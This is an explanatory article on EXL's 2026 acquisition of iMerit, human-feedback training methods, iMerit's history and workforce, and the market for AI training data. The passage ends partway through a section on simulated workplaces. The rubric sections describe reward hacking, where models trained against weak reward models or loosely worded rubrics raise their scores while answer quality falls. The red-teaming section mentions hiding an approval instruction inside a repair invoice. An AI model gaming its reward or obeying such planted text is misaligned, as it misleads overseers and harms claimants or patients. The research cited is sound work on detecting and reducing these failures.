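# EXL's acquisition of the AI data company iMerit

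## The deal in brief and how human judgement trains AI models

ExlService Holdings (EXL), an outsourcing and analytics company based in New York, bought iMerit, a supplier of human-made data for training and testing AI models. EXL (2026) announced the agreement on 24 June 2026 and valued it at up to $310 million, with $170 million upfront and the rest dependent on later milestones. The purchase closed on 31 July, according to Kelley Drye, the law firm that advised iMerit, and EXL announced the completion on 3 August.

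iMerit sells human judgement in a form that a model can learn from. Its customers include frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks), and businesses that adapt such models to their own work. iMerit's *Generative AI Solutions*, a page of its website, lists more than a dozen services, from writing prompts and answers to attacking a finished model. They are easiest to understand in the order in which a developer uses them.

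### Labels and written answers

Data annotation, the oldest kind of work here, means adding labels to raw data. A worker draws an outline around each car in a street photograph and tags it "car". The model predicts where the cars are, and a training program compares the prediction with the worker's outline and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough photographs, the model can mark cars in unlabelled pictures. Kelley Drye still describes iMerit chiefly as an annotation company, with customers in healthcare, autonomous vehicles and geospatial technology. The product menu on iMerit's September 2026 case study, *Tracking Clinical Trial Data at Scale*, lists separate tools for labelling images, video, text, audio and radiology scans.

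Language models need no labels for their first broad training, because the text itself supplies the answers. The model predicts the next word, and the program checks the prediction against the word that actually came next. This produces a model that is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, updated September 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. This further training, called post-training, shapes how a model answers and acts. Most of iMerit's work on language models either supplies data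 for it or tests its results.

Post-training usually begins with written examples. A person writes a question and a good answer, and the model trains to reproduce the answer word by word. The developer leaves the question out of the error calculation so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. Lambert estimates that returns fall off quickly after about a million prompts.

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, a set of 10,000 human-written examples could match the best available. Today large sets of machine-written answers work better for most tasks, and according to Lambert, paid human effort has moved to writing prompts and to problems at the edge of what models can do. One iMerit case study describes work of this kind, a set of 1,000 original mathematics problems with written-out reasoning and step-by-step corrections, covering more than 60 branches of the subject.

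### Comparisons of two answers

Writing a first-rate answer to a hard question is slow. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, and a lot of human feedback (people's comparisons, scores or corrections of model outputs) takes this form. The worker sees one prompt and two answers, and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually uses only which answer the worker preferred, not how strongly. Even if both answers are wrong, the model can still learn from the worker's view of which is less wrong.

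The comparisons train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Call the numbers for two answers R(A) and R(B), and the gap between them d = R(A) − R(B). The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap into a probability with the logistic function:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))**

With equal scores, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

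The developer trains the reward model by penalising it for each comparison. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the worker's choice. Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B, which gives A a probability of about 0.73. If the worker chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the worker chose B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the program changes the two scores much more. After many comparisons, the scores follow the workers' preferences, including any consistent mistakes.

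The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). iMerit offers ratings, corrections and written explanations from specialists as well as plain labels, according to its *RLHF Services* page.

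The reward model only approximates what people want, so if an AI model is trained hard enough against it, the score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare words that happen to score well. Comparisons also become less useful as models change, because they work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A lab with a new model therefore has a reason to buy new comparisons, even though AI models now supply part of this feedback at a far lower price.

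### Rubrics, and what a bad one does

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often skip the reward model because a program can check the final answer or run the code. Insurance decisions and diagnoses have no such check, so developers increasingly score answers with rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes the usual calculation. The weights of the criteria that an answer meets are added up and divided by the total weight, so an answer that meets every criterion earns a reward of 1.

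Take an invented claim. A washing-machine hose bursts and ruins a kitchen floor, and the repair costs $8,000. The policy covers sudden leaks, excludes slow ones and has a $1,000 deductible, the part of the loss that the customer bears. The model's answer accepts the claim, asks for a plumber's report and is easy to follow. It mentions the deductible but then puts the payout at $8,000. An insurance specialist scores it on four criteria:

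| Criterion | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| States that the policy covers the damage because the leak was sudden | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the payout as $7,000, the repair cost less the deductible | 3 | 0 |
| Asks for a plumber's report before payment | 2 | 2 |
| Explains the decision in words a customer can follow | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** |

The training reward is 7/10, or 0.7. This number is useful mainly in comparison with the rewards of other attempts at the same question. Suppose a second answer gets the payout right but omits the plumber's report, earning 8 points and a reward of 0.8. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The average of these two rewards is 0.75, so training favours the second answer, which has the correct payout.

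If the second criterion instead reads "Considers the deductible", the first answer earns the three points because it mentions the deductible, and its reward rises to 1.0. The second answer stays at 0.8. The average is then 0.9, so training favours the first answer, which overpays by $1,000.

Real insurance work splits up in a similar way. In *InsClaimBench*, a 2026 test of AI models on insurance claims, models and human evaluators first judge single rules, then three larger parts of the decision, and then whether the claim is payable and for how much. Scoring the amount separately would catch the error in the $8,000 answer.

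A specialist can't score every answer in a training run. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, sampled 16 answers to each question in sets of about 20,000 questions. Human judgement therefore goes into the rubric or the material behind it, and another language model, the judge, uses the rubric to score the answers. Loose wording is more dangerous when a model does the scoring, because it may not infer a criterion's purpose as a specialist would.

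*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model noted that guidelines differ between regions but never asked the question and gave no schedule, and the judge awarded the point anyway. Part of the problem is wording, since an answer can pass "considers the patient's location" when it should fail "asks for the patient's location". To measure how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, had a stronger model delete whatever the criterion required, and scored them again. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in about 70%.

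Those judges are cheap, and better ones help a good deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, once under a weak judge and once under a strong one. A panel of three frontier models checked the credit that each judge gave for newly satisfied criteria. Under the weak judge, the share of this credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement.

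However, a strong judge doesn't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that frontier models preferred the answers written after training when they were given the rubric, but the answers from before training when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Their evidence for this is only correlational, but it suggests that a specialist should write down the errors to avoid as well as the points to cover.

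The insurance rubric is well worded, but 0.7 is arguably a generous mark for an answer with the wrong payout. A plain weighted sum lets clear prose make up for a serious error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a gate that gives zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, whatever it earns elsewhere. If the specialist marks the payout as essential, the first answer drops from 0.7 to zero. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training starts.

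### Evaluation and red teaming

The same rubric can also be used for evaluation, which measures a model without changing it. The results go to the people who decide whether to release the model, buy it or train it further. Developers have to keep the test questions out of the training data, or a model may score well only because it was trained on the answers.

HealthBench, a 2025 test built from 5,000 health conversations, illustrates the labour involved. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria. This detail is useful because an average score can hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, found that frontier models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower and they remained unreliable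 in emergencies. Models have improved since then, but a hospital choosing one would still want to see its results on emergency cases separately.

iMerit sells this kind of checking too. In one of its case studies, physicians summarise notes from patient visits so that a developer can validate a model's output. For agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with software tools, iMerit scores whether the agent finished the task, used the right tools, respected its limits and handed over to a person when it should have. The company advertises "higher first-pass accuracy" from its specialists, a claim it makes without figures.

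Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail. An ordinary evaluation uses questions that users are likely to ask, while a red-teamer acts as a dishonest or careless user. A red-teamer testing the insurance model might describe a slow leak in increasingly dramatic terms until the model approves the claim, or hide an instruction to approve it inside a repair invoice. When an attack works, the developer can write the correct response and train on it, add a criterion to the rubric, and keep the attack as a test for the next version. iMerit offers adversarial prompts of this kind, checks for harmful content, and rubrics based on a client's safety policies.

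### Why some of this work needs specialists

Almost anyone can outline a car. Workers agree on what a car is, and a supervisor can spot a bad outline at a glance, so a supplier can hire people without special qualifications and train them.

The insurance answers are harder to judge. Many people would choose the one that promises $8,000 because it reads well and offers the customer more money, but someone who knows what a deductible is would catch the mistake. If the hose had dripped for months before it burst, only a person who has handled claims could be relied on to judge whether the policy still covers the floor. If a worker guesses, the reward model will learn the guess and apply it to every similar case. Medicine presents the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Who can do a task depends on the knowledge it requires, whatever the type of data. A person who outlines cars in images all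 day can't be expected to outline a tumour on a chest scan. iMerit keeps full-time staff for high-volume labelling and uses Scholars, its network of specialists, for work that needs professional expertise.

China's Central University of Finance and Economics tested 11 general models on CUFEInse, its own insurance benchmark. The resulting paper, *Design, Results and Industry Implications...* (2025), reports common weaknesses in actuarial work and in reasoning about underwriting and claims. The results date from November 2025, several model generations ago, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for estimating how many remain.

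Gunjal and colleagues tested the value of expertise more directly by training models with different sources of reward and scoring them on HealthBench. The score was 23.9% with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, 32.0% with rubrics an AI model wrote without reference answers, 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians, and 35.9% with rubrics an AI model wrote from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. Expert knowledge thus added about three or four points over machine-written rubrics without it. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, which suggests that specialists may be more useful writing answers than drafting criteria.

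## iMerit before the deal: from image labelling to expert feedback

iMerit began as a way to bring office work to poor neighbourhoods in India, and AI came into it later. Its founder, Radha Ramaswami Basu, had spent 20 years at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard and had taken the software company Support.com public as its chief executive. In 2007 she and Dipak Basu started the Anudip Foundation, which trains disadvantaged young Indians in digital skills. She founded iMerit in 2012, according to iMerit, although one of the company's own slide decks, *Data Annotation Solutions for Enterprise AI*, gives the year as 2013.

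The fullest early account is MIT Solve's *iMerit Technology Services* (2018), iMerit's application to a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company opened its first centre in Metiabruz, a conservative Muslim neighbourhood of Kolkata, and staffed it entirely with women. It included social as well as business aims in its articles of association and capped the share of staff from better-off backgrounds at 40%. By March 2018 it had about 1,300 employees in six centres, five in India and one in New Orleans. By iMerit's own count, half were women and 80% came from families earning under $100 a month, though the application elsewhere gives the cut-off as $200. More than 90% of its customers were in the United States.

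At first these employees sorted product listings for online shops and vetted social media posts. As machine learning spread, customers began to pay for training data instead, and by 2018 a typical task was drawing boxes around vehicles and pedestrians in street scenes. The new work brought in more money, and iMerit reported that its average daily revenue per employee had doubled in three years.

### The investors

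iMerit's early money came from funds that technology billionaires had set up to invest in social ventures. ImpactAlpha's *Tech Veterans Invest $3.5M in iMerit to Boost Digital Job Skills* (2015) reports that Omidyar, the eBay founder, supplied $1 million in start-up funding. In October 2015 his Omidyar Network, the Michael and Susan Dell Foundation and Khosla Impact together invested another $3.5 million. iMerit has since named the same three as its initial investors, but both sums come from ImpactAlpha's report.

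The largest confirmed funding round came in February 2020, when iMerit (2020) announced a $20 million investment led by CDC Group, a development investor owned by the British government and since renamed British International Investment (BII). It was CDC's first investment in the AI industry. CDC had social reasons for investing. Sapra (2020), in *This Indian startup just raised $20 million to create new opportunities*, reported a CDC manager's estimate that about 80% of iMerit's workforce came from lower-income areas.

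The funding database Startup Intros lists a further $12.8 million from BII in November 2021, but in TechCrunch's *iMerit believes better quality data, not more data, is the future of AI* (2025), Basu says the company had raised nothing since 2020. BII may have bought shares from an existing holder, which would bring the company no new money, but that is a guess.

When EXL announced the purchase, VCCircle ran the headline *MSDF, Omidyar, Khosla Impact, BII strike multibaggers with iMerit exit* (2026). "Multibagger" is investors' slang for a holding worth several times its cost. The claim is plausible, since the upfront consideration of $170 million is nearly seven times the $24.5 million raised in confirmed and reported rounds up to 2020, or about 4.6 times the total if the doubtful 2021 round is included. Each investor's actual return depends on the size of its stake and what it paid, so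 it may differ from both multiples.

The same announcements came with hiring plans, and iMerit fell well short of them:

| Plan | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2015: 6,000 employees in 15 centres within five years | About 3,000 employees in nine centres in February 2020 |
| 2018: 10,000 employees and $50 million in revenue within a year | About 3,000 employees in February 2020 |
| February 2020: 10,000 employees by 2023 | About 5,000 employees in May 2025 |

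One likely reason is that software took over much of the simple labelling. Basu told the Straits Times this in May 2025, in an article that iMerit has reposted. The founder of NextWealth, a competitor, told the same reporter, Mohan, in *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians* that a project that once needed 100 people now needed 30, although he had more projects. A company in this position can grow by moving to work that software can't yet do, and iMerit's next two steps were towards such work.

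### Ango Hub and Scholars

In August 2023 iMerit (2023) launched Ango Hub, its software for assigning, doing and checking annotation and feedback work. It had acquired the software by buying Ango.ai, a small firm that Gökalp and Gökhan Urul founded in Ankara in 2020. According to Startup Teknoloji, Ango.ai raised $720,000 in 2021, and the two companies did not disclose the sale price. iMerit already had its own delivery software, so the purchase was an upgrade.

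iMerit then spent about a year building its Scholars network, mainly with healthcare specialists, and opened it widely on 9 July 2025. The network had more than 4,000 members by then, and Basu told TechCrunch that the company could afford to expand it to 10,000 with its own cash. Members join by invitation and include physicians, mathematicians, lawyers and linguists.

They work in a part of Ango Hub called Deep Reasoning Lab, where a specialist can question a model, follow its written reasoning and correct it. In one project that iMerit (2025) describes, mathematicians guided a model past the steps where its solutions had failed. In another, for a consumer technology company, iMerit supplied 80 experts in fields from law to philosophy, who produced 2,000 tasks covering more than 30 types of reasoning.

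iMerit's description of itself changed as its work did. Its 2020 press release ended with a paragraph about a business that "drives social and economic change" by hiring from an "under-resourced talent pool". The equivalent paragraphs in its 2025 release and EXL's deal announcement don't mention low-income workers. iMerit may still have been hiring them, but it no longer presented this to customers as the main point.

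### Who does the work, and on what terms

The best independent account of iMerit's labelling work dates from 2019. The Irish Times' *Coughing, colonoscopies and porn* reprints a New York Times article by a reporter who visited five iMerit offices. In Bhubaneswar he met Namita Pradhan, aged 24, who watched about a dozen colonoscopy videos in an eight-hour day and drew boxes around polyps, growths that can become cancerous. She and her colleagues earned $150 to $200 a month, about average for data entry there and enough to pay for an apartment. An iMerit executive told the reporter that each of them brought in $800 to $1,000 a month. Wages took roughly a fifth of that revenue, and the rest had to cover offices, training, managers and sales as well as any profit.

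These were steady jobs with training, which many data labellers did not have. Kristy Milland, who labelled data at home through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service, was paid by the click, at three cents each on her first project, and had no health cover or holidays. She called the work "horrifically exploitative". The reporter took a more favourable view of the jobs at iMerit's Indian offices, regarding them as a route into the middle class.

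iMerit's workers labelled some disturbing images, because its customers included companies building filters for pornography and violence. Liz O'Sullivan, who had managed annotation at one such customer, Clarifai, said that iMerit limited exposure by mixing these images with harmless ones and had the work done in separate rooms, while other suppliers set no limit. She had worked closely with iMerit, so she was well informed but not neutral. iMerit said it did not compel anyone to look at offensive material.

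By May 2025 iMerit had about 5,000 employees, with 12 centres in India and others in Bhutan and the United States. Most employees were graduates, and most were under 35. Mohan reports that annual staff turnover at iMerit and NextWealth was only 5% to 10%, which is rare in Indian information technology. She puts the typical cost to an employer of an annotation specialist at $5 to $7 an hour in India and $25 to $35 in the United States, but her article does not give iMerit's salaries.

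Reports on the wider Indian industry are less flattering. TIME describes it as dominated by companies that pay close to the legal minimum and sell the data abroad at a large mark-up. Annotators in Noida and Gurugram, near Delhi, told ThePrint about long hours, strict targets and low wages. They also lost out when employers closed offices and moved the work online. These reports are a reason to want newer pay figures for iMerit than those from 2019, though they are not direct evidence about the company, whose full-time jobs may well be better than most.

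Even less is known about the terms for Scholars. iMerit advertises remote work in teams and, in a post about the start of the programme, calls its members "more than contractors or consultants", which leaves their employment status unclear. The launch release has no pay rates. For comparison, Indika AI, a Mumbai company with a similar pool of on-demand specialists, told Mohan that it paid radiologists and lawyers a base rate of $3 to $6 an hour. iMerit claimed a 91% retention rate when it opened Scholars to all customers. The network was then about a year old, so this figure can't show whether specialists stay for several years.

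### One job, from instructions to delivery

Suppose an American company building software to spot polyps sends iMerit 10,000 frames of colonoscopy video. This example is invented, but it follows the usual steps of annotation and takes some details from iMerit's real projects.

The first task is to write the instructions. "Mark every polyp" is unclear when a frame is blurred or a polyp is half hidden behind a fold of tissue. The customer and a project manager decide how to handle these cases, choose between boxes and exact outlines, and set up the sequence of steps in Ango Hub. They also need some frames with trusted answers. For radiology, iMerit's *Radiology Annotation* describes a network of US board-certified radiologists who set benchmarks and validate data, while cheaper teams around the world do most of the labelling.

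The manager then assigns the frames to people who have trained for the task. Pradhan trained over seven days of video calls with a doctor in California who no longer practised. Sani Bari, the surgeon who set up iMerit's medical business, told Mohan that senior surgeons cost too much to use on basic tasks, so they teach experienced annotators "very narrow but deep skills", such as the anatomy of the digestive tract. But George Shih, a radiologist who co-founded a medical AI company, told the New York Times reporter that the labelling itself needed people with a medical background.

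An annotator opens a frame, draws a box around an object and picks a label. In video, software can save a lot of this effort. If the annotator marks an object in one frame and again a second later, the program can estimate its position in between, and the annotator then corrects the estimates.

A reviewer, usually a more experienced annotator, next checks the boxes and sends faulty ones back with a comment. For a sample of frames, two people label the same frames without seeing each other's answers. If one marks a polyp and the other sees only a fold, a senior reviewer or physician decides. When the same dispute keeps coming up, the instructions are probably at fault. The manager then rewrites them and has the affected frames labelled again, because each earlier ruling settled only one frame.

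Finally, iMerit exports a file that lists each frame, with the coordinates and label of each box. The customer runs its own checks and may reject part of the batch before training a model on the rest.

### Measuring agreement

The frames that two people labelled separately give the manager a measure of consistency. Suppose Pradhan and a colleague each look at 100 frames and decide whether there is a polyp:

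| | Colleague: polyp | Colleague: no polyp |
|---|---|---|
| **Pradhan: polyp** | 45 | 5 |
| **Pradhan: no polyp** | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 90 frames, which looks impressive, but two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. Each annotator chose "polyp" for 50 of the 100 frames. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "polyp" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and "no polyp" another 25%, so they would agree by chance 50% of the time. This gives κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which means their agreement is 80% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance.

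The correction for chance matters most when annotators are looking for something rare. Suppose each annotator marks a polyp in only five of the 100 frames, and they never pick the same frame. Their raw agreement is still 90%, as before, but it consists entirely of frames that both left unmarked. Chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05.

Accuracy figures have the same weakness. In its 2020 funding announcement, iMerit advertised "over 98% accuracy". If polyps appear in 2% of frames, a worker who never marks one is right on 98% of them. A buyer should ask what share of the polyps the annotators found and what share of their marks were wrong.

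A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct. If the doctor who trained both annotators taught them to ignore flat polyps, they will both ignore them and still agree. Two tired workers may also agree only because each accepted a box that software proposed, without judging the image independently. So the manager also needs frames with trusted answers from someone outside the team.

A low kappa can have causes other than careless work. The frame may be too blurred for anyone to judge. People comparing two chatbot answers may want different things, and forcing them to agree would remove information the developer could use. Kappa also measures agreement only on the label. Two workers can both find the polyp but draw quite different boxes around it, so a manager also measures how much the boxes overlap.

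### Two projects, as iMerit tells them

iMerit publishes case studies to win customers, and it picks which projects to write up. iMerit's *Accelerating 3D Sensor Fusion* concerns driving data from cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. A worker has to place a three-dimensional box around each object in the cloud and match it to the camera image. Doing this by hand was slow, and the customer's manual quality checks had become a bottleneck.

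iMerit gave its annotators a side-by-side view of both kinds of data, a tool that snapped boxes to the densest points, and automatic tracking of objects between frames. The customer, whom iMerit quotes, reported that monthly output had doubled and that its quality team rejected significantly fewer labels. The rejection rate is the more telling result, because the customer's own checkers decided what to reject. Output can double because tools improve, but also because more people join the project.

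The medical example is newer. Several companies sell AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and write the clinical note. iMerit (2025) describes a project in which physicians worked with such a model to improve its notes, but the company published no scores from before and after. Basu told TechCrunch that a scribe built without a physician's expertise might be 50% or 60% accurate, while customers would want 99%. She gave these figures to explain why experts are needed, not as results from the project.

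A better-documented case is the team of Sushovan Das, a 28-year-old dentist who left clinical practice for iMerit. In 2025 he led 35 annotators training an American healthcare company's model to read ultrasound and X-ray reports and identify whether a cancer had spread locally or further away. Mohan reported on the people rather than the model's performance. The team's staffing shows that one clinically trained person can lead several dozen annotators, so iMerit needs far fewer specialists than the phrase "expert feedback" suggests.

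### Customers, revenue and growth

iMerit rarely names its customers, citing confidentiality agreements. In 2019 it disclosed that its staff worked on SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's data-labelling service, and it had earlier listed Microsoft as a client. By July 2025 it counted among its customers three of the seven biggest generative AI companies, eight leading autonomous vehicle companies, two of the three largest cloud providers and three US government agencies. These are the company's own counts, and they leave out how much each customer spends. If one or two AI companies account for most of the generative AI revenue, losing one would hurt far more than the length of the list suggests.

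iMerit's revenue for the year to March 2026 was $59 million, according to a preliminary, unaudited figure in Quartr's *Exlservice (EXLS) M&A announcement summary* (2026). The summary attributes the growth to generative AI. In July 2025, Basu said the company was profitable but did not give an amount.

In February 2020 iMerit said that it had grown by more than 100% a year for three years, but it gave no revenue figure. Its growth since then can be roughly estimated from the 2019 numbers. If each of its 3,000 employees brought in $800 to $1,000 a month, annual revenue was about $29 million to $36 million. Reaching $59 million six years later would mean average growth of around 9% to 13% a year. The true rate could lie outside this range, because managers and sales staff don't bring in revenue as annotators do, and American workers bring in more.

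Dividing iMerit's revenue of $59 million by its 5,000 employees in May 2025 gives $11,800 per employee a year, within the range of $9,600 to $12,000 that the 2019 figures imply for a labeller. The comparison is crude, and the revenue includes work by Scholars, who are not in the headcount. Even so, the figures show no sign that the move to expert work had greatly increased revenue per employee across the workforce as a whole by early 2026.

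Growth seems to have picked up recently. In its second-quarter results, EXL (2026) forecast that iMerit would add $28 million to $32 million to its revenue in the five months from closing to the end of December. At an annual rate, that is $67 million to $77 million, or 14% to 30% more than the $59 million. The midpoints of the two periods are about a year apart, so the gap is a fair estimate of the annual growth EXL expected when it completed the purchase.

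## The market for human training data from 2025 to mid-2026

The growth EXL expected from iMerit was slow for its market. Mercor, an American rival founded in 2023, doubled its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) in four months of 2026, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Mercor had benefited from a rush to win customers that began in June 2025, when Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of training data.

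### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its earlier valuation. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes the shares as non-voting, and Meta told investors in a quarterly filing, reproduced by Equibles, that it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. Wang took about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees to Meta, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

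Scale's other customers were worried all the same, because a supplier of training data learns a lot about the companies it works for. They often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, according to *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted by Ada Derana. Even an ordinary order can reveal plans that would interest a competitor. A lab that suddenly asks for thousands of tax problems is probably about to improve its model's tax advice.

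Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, that Microsoft was also pulling back, and that Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. They said Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving Scale, but its spokesperson told Metz that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had begun to wind down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. The deal sped up a move that had already started for other reasons.

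Scale's business held up better than the reports suggested. In July 2025 it cut 200 jobs, 14% of its staff, which its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, blamed on expanding its generative AI work too quickly, according to Benzinga's *Scale AI Slashes 14% Of Workforce After Meta's $14 Billion Investment*. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, about 15% more than the year before. Scale AI (2026) also said that its data business did best in the second half of the year and had become profitable. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate Meta's spending from other customers'. Meta had promised to deepen its data work with Scale, so its spending may have replaced much of the business that Scale lost from Meta's rivals.

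Customers seem to have worried less about Meta's voting rights than about what Meta might find out. They also had reason to stay wary, because when Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive in July 2026, it quoted Wang as chairman of its board, and he was by then running Meta's AI work.

Competitors tried to benefit from this. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was now "essential" for the leading labs. The head of Labelbox forecast hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year, and the head of Handshake, which recruits people with doctorates, said that demand had tripled overnight. All three had a commercial interest in making these claims.

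A data company that no AI lab owns can still put its customers' secrets at risk. Mercor is independent of the labs, but hackers breached its data in the spring of 2026 and Meta suspended its work with the company, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers.

### What investors paid for the suppliers

Surge AI, founded in 2020, was larger than Scale but much less well known. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire on Forbes’ 400 richest* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that it had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and had never taken outside funding. Forbes estimated the founder's fortune at $18 billion, which implies a company value of $24 billion given his 75% stake. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives revenue of $1.4 billion for 2025 and a valuation, from funding talks, of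 up to $30 billion.

Mercor raised $350 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion (Mercor, 2025). Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to documents described in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein). This implies gross revenue of about $361 million for 2025. By July 2026 Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, and in November *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (EconoTimes) reported a $750 million round at that valuation.

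| Supplier | Valuation | Revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $29 billion, June 2025 | $870 million in 2024 | 33 |
| Surge AI | $24 billion, estimate of September 2025 | $1.2 billion in 2024 | 20 |
| Surge AI | $30 billion, funding talks in 2025 | $1.4 billion in 2025 | 21 |
| Mercor | $10 billion, October 2025 | about $361 million in 2025 | 28 |
| Mercor | $20 billion, round reported in November 2026 | $2 billion, annualised, June 2026 | 10 |

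Mercor's valuation-to-revenue ratios are misleadingly low because its revenue includes money it passes on to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), reports that contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The $10 billion valuation is about 100 times gross profit, and the $20 billion valuation is about 30 times. Surge also uses contractors, more than a million according to its founder, so its revenue may need the same correction.

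Investors kept paying high prices for young companies after EXL agreed to buy iMerit for only a few times its revenue. AfterQuery, which also supplies training data, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and $3.2 billion in September, according to *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an article from the Chinese business site 钛媒体. In China, investors valued one start-up at $1 billion on orders of $30 million, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. An investor who pays 33 times a company's orders is betting on what it may become, so these prices are a poor guide to the value of an established supplier with thousands of employees.

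### Specialists by the hour

By 2025, buyers wanted people with expertise the models lacked, as OpenAI's complaint about Scale illustrates. Scale started with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images, then recruited nurses and people with doctorates as models improved and the labs' demands changed. Reuters reported that a single annotation could cost up to $100.

In October 2025 Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors an average of $85 an hour, and over $1.5 million a day in total, according to Data Phoenix. The hourly rate is at least 12 times what an annotation specialist typically costs an employer in India, although the jobs are hardly comparable. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours of work, or about 35 minutes a day for each of 30,000 people, so most of them must have been working occasionally, alongside other jobs. By mid-2026 Mercor said it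 was paying experts $4 million a day.

Many of these specialists write rubrics or the difficult questions that go with them. Buyers also pay for records of people at work. In China, a record of how someone used an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete work process about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). Industry insiders gave these asking prices to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 for *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). At these prices, 10,000 application records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

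### Simulated workplaces

A model can also learn by doing the work in a training environment. To teach a model to handle the burst washing-machine hose claim from the first section, a supplier builds a copy of an insurer's claims software and fills it with invented customers, policies and invoices. An AI agent is then told to settle the claim. It opens the policy, requests the plumber's report, reads it and enters a payment.

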